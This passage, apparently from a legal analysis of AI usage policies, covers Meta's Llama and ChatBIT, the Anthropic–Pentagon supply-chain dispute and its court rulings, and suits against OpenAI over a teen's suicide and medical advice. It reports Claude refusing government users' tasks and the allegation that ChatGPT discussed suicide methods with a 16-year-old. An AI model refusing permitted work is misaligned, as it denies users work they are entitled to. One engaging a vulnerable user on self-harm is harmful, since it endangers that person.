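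Meta called any use by the Chinese military "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered next to China's own spending on AI. Meta could not take the model back, and it had learned of the use from a published paper, which a more secretive user wouldn't have written. Within days, Meta announced the exception for US defense agencies described earlier. Reuters could not establish how capable ChatBIT was or whether the military had put it into service. The case is therefore good evidence that Meta couldn't stop the use, but not that the use made much difference.

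Most breaches are probably less deliberate, because developers lose track of the terms as a model passes from one developer to the next. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the licenses of 1.6 million models and 364,000 datasets on Hugging Face, and followed the models into 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms by releasing their work under a permissive license.

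The figure measures dropped license terms, not dangerous uses. A photo-sorting application may drop a ban on weapons without anyone building a weapon. The restrictive terms also include conditions unrelated to safety, such as limits on commercial use, and the original license may still bind a developer who forgot to mention it. But a later user who reads only the application's license will not learn of the model's restrictions. Even Microsoft, a large company with a signed contract, didn't always pass on Sun's Java warning.

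### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest dispute over an AI usage policy began when the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's rules before anyone had broken them. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

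Anthropic had loosened its rules for these customers, who could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its remaining restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

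The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to explain why Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for autonomous warfare and surveillance. The restriction on autonomous warfare was mainly failure-based. Anthropic didn't think Claude could do the job reliably, and a mistake could kill people. Sun excluded weapons systems in 1996 for a similar reason. The restriction on surveillance was mostly purpose-based. Anthropic argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, so surveillance could be lawful and still be wrong. It also had a failure-based concern, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

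The Pentagon held that elected officials and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had already offered several times to help move the Pentagon to another vendor.

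On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. He made the formal determinations on March 3. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

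#### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and Anthropic sued over its designation under that law in San Francisco. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person", and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

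The early rulings differed. Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic had estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

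#### The California ruling

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk and that the designation was arbitrary.

Lin's reasoning relied heavily on what Anthropic could technically do. The Pentagon's risk assessment had assumed that the company had a back door into Claude after delivery. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer defended that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't see them, and the monitoring couldn't interfere with the model. The two restrictions were therefore "a purely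 contractual limit". Anthropic was in much the same position as Sun in enforcing them, although Claude was a commercial product and not a free download.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thought the Pentagon's behavior contradicted the government's remaining argument, that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security. Just after it, his department kept negotiating and told Anthropic that they were "very close". The government was still discussing work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model when Judge Lin ruled. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not impose much wider penalties on Anthropic.

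#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

The decision depended on the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Such a risk exists if anyone might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The aim or effect must be to spy on, "deny", disrupt or manipulate how the product works or how people use it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains how the majority read two of these verbs. It is an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority took "manipulate"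 to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" to mean decline to grant something, so neither verb requires a bad motive.

On that reading, training a model to refuse certain requests fits the definition. Anthropic controls Claude's design in training, so Claude declines some of its user's requests. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what the company does, not why. It added that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. At least one of these incidents is weak evidence about the military's version, because it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

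Anthropic repeated that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Lin had considered what Anthropic could do to a model it had already delivered, whereas Katsas also considered the next version. Both points are sound. The Pentagon could test a new version before installing it, but tests might not reveal how the model would respond to an unusual order in combat.

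The Pentagon also cited a disagreement over an actual operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Press reports in the court record connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had said publicly that the company had never objected to particular operations.

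On free speech, the majority disagreed with Lin directly. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept expanding their relationship, and Hegseth acted only after the company rejected his contract term. This is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but weaker evidence about why Hegseth chose such a severe response, since he could have ended the contract instead, and his announcement also attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

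The law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying from the company. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the government had needed to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines". The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. This is the government's best practical argument, because ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from the systems that contractors were building for the government.

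#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. The verb "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she interpreted it in light of those terms to cover deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had not deceived anyone, since it put its restrictions in a contract and defended them openly. Judge Henderson did not believe Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of such terms.

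She also wrote, as quoted by CCIA, that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Any company that replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

Her reading makes better sense of the list of verbs. The majority's reading is possible, since "extract data" doesn't have to be malicious, but it covers a great deal of ordinary software. For example, a license key that expires at the end of a subscription controls a program's operation so as to deny its use. The majority could reply that an official must still find an exclusion necessary for national security, but courts defer to officials on that question.

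The word "able" in Henderson's description explains why the ruling matters for usage policies. A license clause like Sun's doesn't change how a program runs. A provider that can train its rules into a model can exclude uses far more effectively, but customers whose work depends on the model then have more reason to fear the exclusion. A military could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers and retraining it as it likes, if a good enough one is available.

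#### After the rulings

The D.C. Circuit did not overrule Lin. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about section 3252, which has the narrower definition, but held that those conclusions didn't control the broader 2018 law. Anthropic therefore had one designation set aside and another in force.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) supports Anthropic's reading with the law's legislative history and criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C.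 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the judges would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

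## Usage policies as a defense when an AI user is harmed

An AI provider can also cite its usage policy in court after a user is hurt. OpenAI did so in a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued the company that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability.

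In their complaint, summarized in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Adam's parents allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework and gradually began to confide in it. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and was discussing methods with him by January 2025. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

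OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025, and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of the chatbot, or to his using it in ways that the company had not authorized or could not have foreseen, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI's terms require users to follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The company also cited a rule that users under 18 need a parent's consent.

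Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used only selected parts of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

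The counts cited by each side are weaker evidence than they seem, and the full transcripts are much better. A message that gives a helpline number also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the 100 referrals. A referral does little good if the same conversation then returns to suicide methods.

### No ruling on the terms yet

No court is known to have decided how far OpenAI's terms protect it from liability. The known rulings since November 2025 concern how courts will manage a growing number of similar suits.

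On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined *Raine* with 11 other suits in one coordinated proceeding. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported the coordination and that Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases, including any argument about whether the claims were legally sound, until a trial judge took over. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file new cases.

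Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August he approved the lawyers who will lead it for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Press reports give no trial date for *Raine*.

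In a federal suit over a murder-suicide, a judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the case was too similar to one in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the two cases will proceed at the same time. The ruling did not address OpenAI's terms.

California courts haven't settled whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which matters because strict liability applies only to products. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over another teenager's suicide. It did so because the claims concerned the chatbot's design features. The court ruled before anyone had proved the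 facts, and its decision doesn't bind California's courts.

If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI's terms will probably matter less. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), California's Supreme Court held that a car dealer's limits on its contractual liability did not matter once the dealer was strictly liable for a defective car. In their strict liability claim, the Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Terms that hardly anyone reads do little to lower those expectations. If ChatGPT is a service, the families still have their negligence claims, and the terms could matter more to those.

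### What OpenAI would have to prove

Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defense only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI will find this hard to show, because it forbids using its chatbot for self-harm and so evidently foresaw that someone might do so, and because its own software flagged Adam's messages.

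It would be easier for OpenAI to prove that Adam was only partly responsible. California juries can divide fault by percentage, so this argument could lower the damages. The jury would compare his conduct with that of a reasonably careful 16-year-old, not an adult.

It is awkward for a provider to defend itself by arguing that the user broke its rule against self-harm, because that rule exists to protect the user. Holding a violation against the user makes sense for a rule that protects other people, such as a ban on building weapons. A user who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is showing the provider that they need protection.

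The policy might help OpenAI more as evidence that it took care. OpenAI could tell the jury that it banned the use and trained ChatGPT to refer people to help. The parents could answer that a company isn't enforcing its policy if its software flags hundreds of such messages and it lets the conversations continue.

OpenAI may not be able to rely on its terms as a contract. California's Family Code lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them. Adults can dispute whether they accepted a particular version. Law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in a KQED report on a suit against xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, calls courts "inconsistent" about updated terms. He thinks the details of the user interface matter a great deal. Some victims never accepted any terms. In the murder-suicide case, a man killed his mother, and OpenAI can't argue that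 she misused ChatGPT.

### Suits over medical advice

Two suits filed in California in 2026 concern medical advice from ChatGPT. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a July suit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He claims this led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs usually caused by a blood clot. In October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication keeping her alive, and so was effectively practicing medicine without a license.

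Both suits are about errors, so the relevant rule is OpenAI's requirement that a licensed professional be involved in tailored medical advice. That rule makes sense for a clinic that passes ChatGPT's answers on to patients, but it fits these two users poorly. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to come off a drug is getting advice from OpenAI's own software, not giving it to anyone.

OpenAI has a better argument in the disclaimer in its terms, which tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. But if a chatbot asks for a patient's current dose and then writes out a week-by-week schedule, the patient may reasonably trust that specific answer over a general warning. OpenAI could also dispute causation, for example by showing that the pastor would have delayed care anyway. So far, the public accounts of both suits mainly give the plaintiffs' side.

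California law is unclear on whether a disclaimer could defeat a harmed user's negligence claim. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital required a patient to sign on admission, because medical care is a necessity and the patient was in no position to bargain. But California courts enforce gym releases that exclude liability for ordinary negligence. A chatbot is optional, like a gym, but a person who can't afford a doctor may depend on it for medical advice.

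On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits that mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims in its marketing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists dangerous medical advice among the harms in these complaints. The states also dispute OpenAI's portrayal of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". OpenAI's terms are a weaker defense against a state, which never agreed to them and is suing over what the company led consumers to believe. OpenAI can still point to its warnings as part of what it told those consumers.

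### Intended use and health chatbots

Medical regulators have long dealt with sellers who disclaim a use while encouraging it. In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA can infer that intention from the maker's claims and advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale, so a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence.

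The fitness company WHOOP, for example, sold a wristband that estimated the wearer's blood pressure, and presented this as a wellness feature. In July 2025 the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter based on what the feature did, regardless of what WHOOP called it. The agency reasoned that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. In January 2026, however, it relaxed its guidance to let some blood pressure estimates count as wellness features, so the boundary between wellness features and medical devices partly reflects policy.

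Health chatbots raise the same issue. Congress has exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from being classed as a medical device, as long as they can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, so a chatbot sold to help patients adjust their seizure medication would probably be a medical device, whatever its terms say.

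It is harder to tell whether a general-purpose chatbot is a medical device, because the same software answers questions about medicine, cooking and tax. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That disclaimer is evidence against a medical purpose, but inviting users to connect their records is evidence for one. It is uncertain whether the FDA has publicly acted against any general-purpose chatbot over medical advice.

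The FDA's rules determine what a company must do before selling a device, not whether it owes an injured user money. But a plaintiff's lawyer can use the same evidence to argue that a disclaimer does not describe how the company expected people to use its product.

### The new European liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, settles some questions that are still open in California. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Article 4 defines software as a product. The recitals, which explain the articles, include AI systems and software used as an online service, so a provider would gain little by calling its chatbot a service. Liability is strict and can cover medically recognized harm to psychological health.

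Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the company presents the product, including its instructions, and the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". Under Recital 31, this use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the foreseeable behavior of children. The recital also states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

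Article 15 bars a company from using a contract term to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person under the directive. But Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A European provider could therefore cite its usage policy to argue that a user ignored clear instructions, though the policy couldn't cancel the user's claim.

Bad advice may be an exception, because the recitals also state that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A provider could argue that a chatbot's incorrect dosage advice is also just information. The patient could reply that the defect is in the software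 that produced the advice. The patient's argument is better, since the new directive covers AI systems and a chatbot generates each answer itself, but courts have yet to rule on it.

### When a general system becomes high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates AI before an accident and doesn't compensate victims. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and AI in medical devices that need outside approval. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. If a provider bans hiring decisions in its usage policy but advertises its chatbot to recruiters, the advertising is evidence that hiring is an intended purpose.

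A customer may also change a system's purpose. Under Article 25, a company that makes a general-purpose system high-risk in this way counts as the provider of the high-risk system. An employer that turns an office chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to manage the tool's risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. It is less clear whether a manager who pastes three job applications into the chatbot has changed its purpose.

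Under the AI Act, the original provider must normally help the new provider by supplying information and technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A use exclusion therefore has a definite legal effect, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, because an employer that ignores it has to meet the high-risk duties with less information about the model.

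These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

The Act also required the European Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2, 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline. Its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models deal with a different exclusion. If a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market, a company that still builds the model into a system and sells that system there becomes the model's provider. This suggests that the Commission is willing to honor explicit exclusions, although it is much easier to check where a company sells a system than what each customer does with it.

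### American bills on AI disclaimers

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bring US law closer to the European directive. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. Developers could not use contract terms to waive users' rights or "unreasonably" limit their own liability, though courts would have to decide which limits are unreasonable. A business that deliberately used a system contrary to its intended use could be liable as if it were the developer. The bill has not become law and will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

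New York's Senate Bill 7263 would make a chatbot's owner liable for harm that results when the chatbot gives advice only a licensed professional may give. The owner could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The bill was before the state senate in early 2026 and will lapse at the end of the year if it has not passed.

Two California laws have been in force since January 1, 2026, but neither voids disclaimers in general. Assembly Bill 316 stops companies from arguing that they aren't responsible because their AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation or blame the injured person, so the law would not block OpenAI's misuse defense in *Raine*. Assembly Bill 489 forbids AI products to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. A chatbot that introduced itself as a doctor could therefore break the law even if its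 terms disclaimed medical advice.

### A clinic that breaks the terms

Suppose an American clinic subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot. The terms require a qualified professional to review any medical advice before it reaches a patient, and make the customer indemnify the provider if a breach leads to a claim. An assistant at the clinic enters a patient's weight and kidney test results, and the chatbot gives a dose ten times too high because it misplaces a decimal point. The assistant sends the dose to the patient without showing it to a doctor. The patient takes it and suffers permanent kidney damage.

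| Who cites the policy | Against whom | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Clinic | Evidence that the clinic ignored a safety rule |
| Patient | Provider | Evidence that the provider foresaw unreviewed dosing |
| Provider | Patient | Evidence that the provider gave a warning and that the clinic was mainly at fault; no contractual defense |
| Provider | Clinic | A claim for breach and indemnity, and grounds to close the account |
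| Clinic | Patient | No defense, since the rule restricts the clinic |

The patient's strongest claim is against the clinic. A jury could treat the clinic's skipped review much as the jury in the pelvic mesh case treated Bard's disregard of its supplier's warning. The patient's claim against the provider would be stronger if the provider's sales staff had recommended the chatbot for dosing, or if its monitoring had shown that the clinic was sending out doses within seconds of receiving them.

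Suppose the jury sets the damages at $1 million and assigns 80 percent of the fault to the clinic and 20 percent to the provider. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the clinic owes the patient $800,000 and the provider owes $200,000. If the provider also spent $150,000 on lawyers and the indemnity covers both sums, the provider can demand $350,000 from the clinic. The clinic's total bill is $1.15 million, and the provider ends up paying nothing.

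The result changes if the clinic has only $300,000, including its insurance coverage, and all of it goes to the patient. The patient then gets $500,000 in total, including the provider's share, and the provider's indemnity is worthless because the clinic has no money left to pay it.

Under the new European directive, the patient could claim the full $1 million from the provider if the chatbot was defective, because the clinic's carelessness doesn't reduce the provider's liability to the patient. The provider could then seek to recover money from the clinic, but would get at most $300,000. The usage policy would be the same in both places, but the loss from the clinic's inability to pay would fall mostly on the provider in Europe and mostly on the patient in the American state.

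If a doctor had checked the dose and missed the error, the clinic would have followed the review rule. The provider could then claim an indemnity only if its terms allowed one for any use of the service, as most of the terms Newman and Sawicki studied did.
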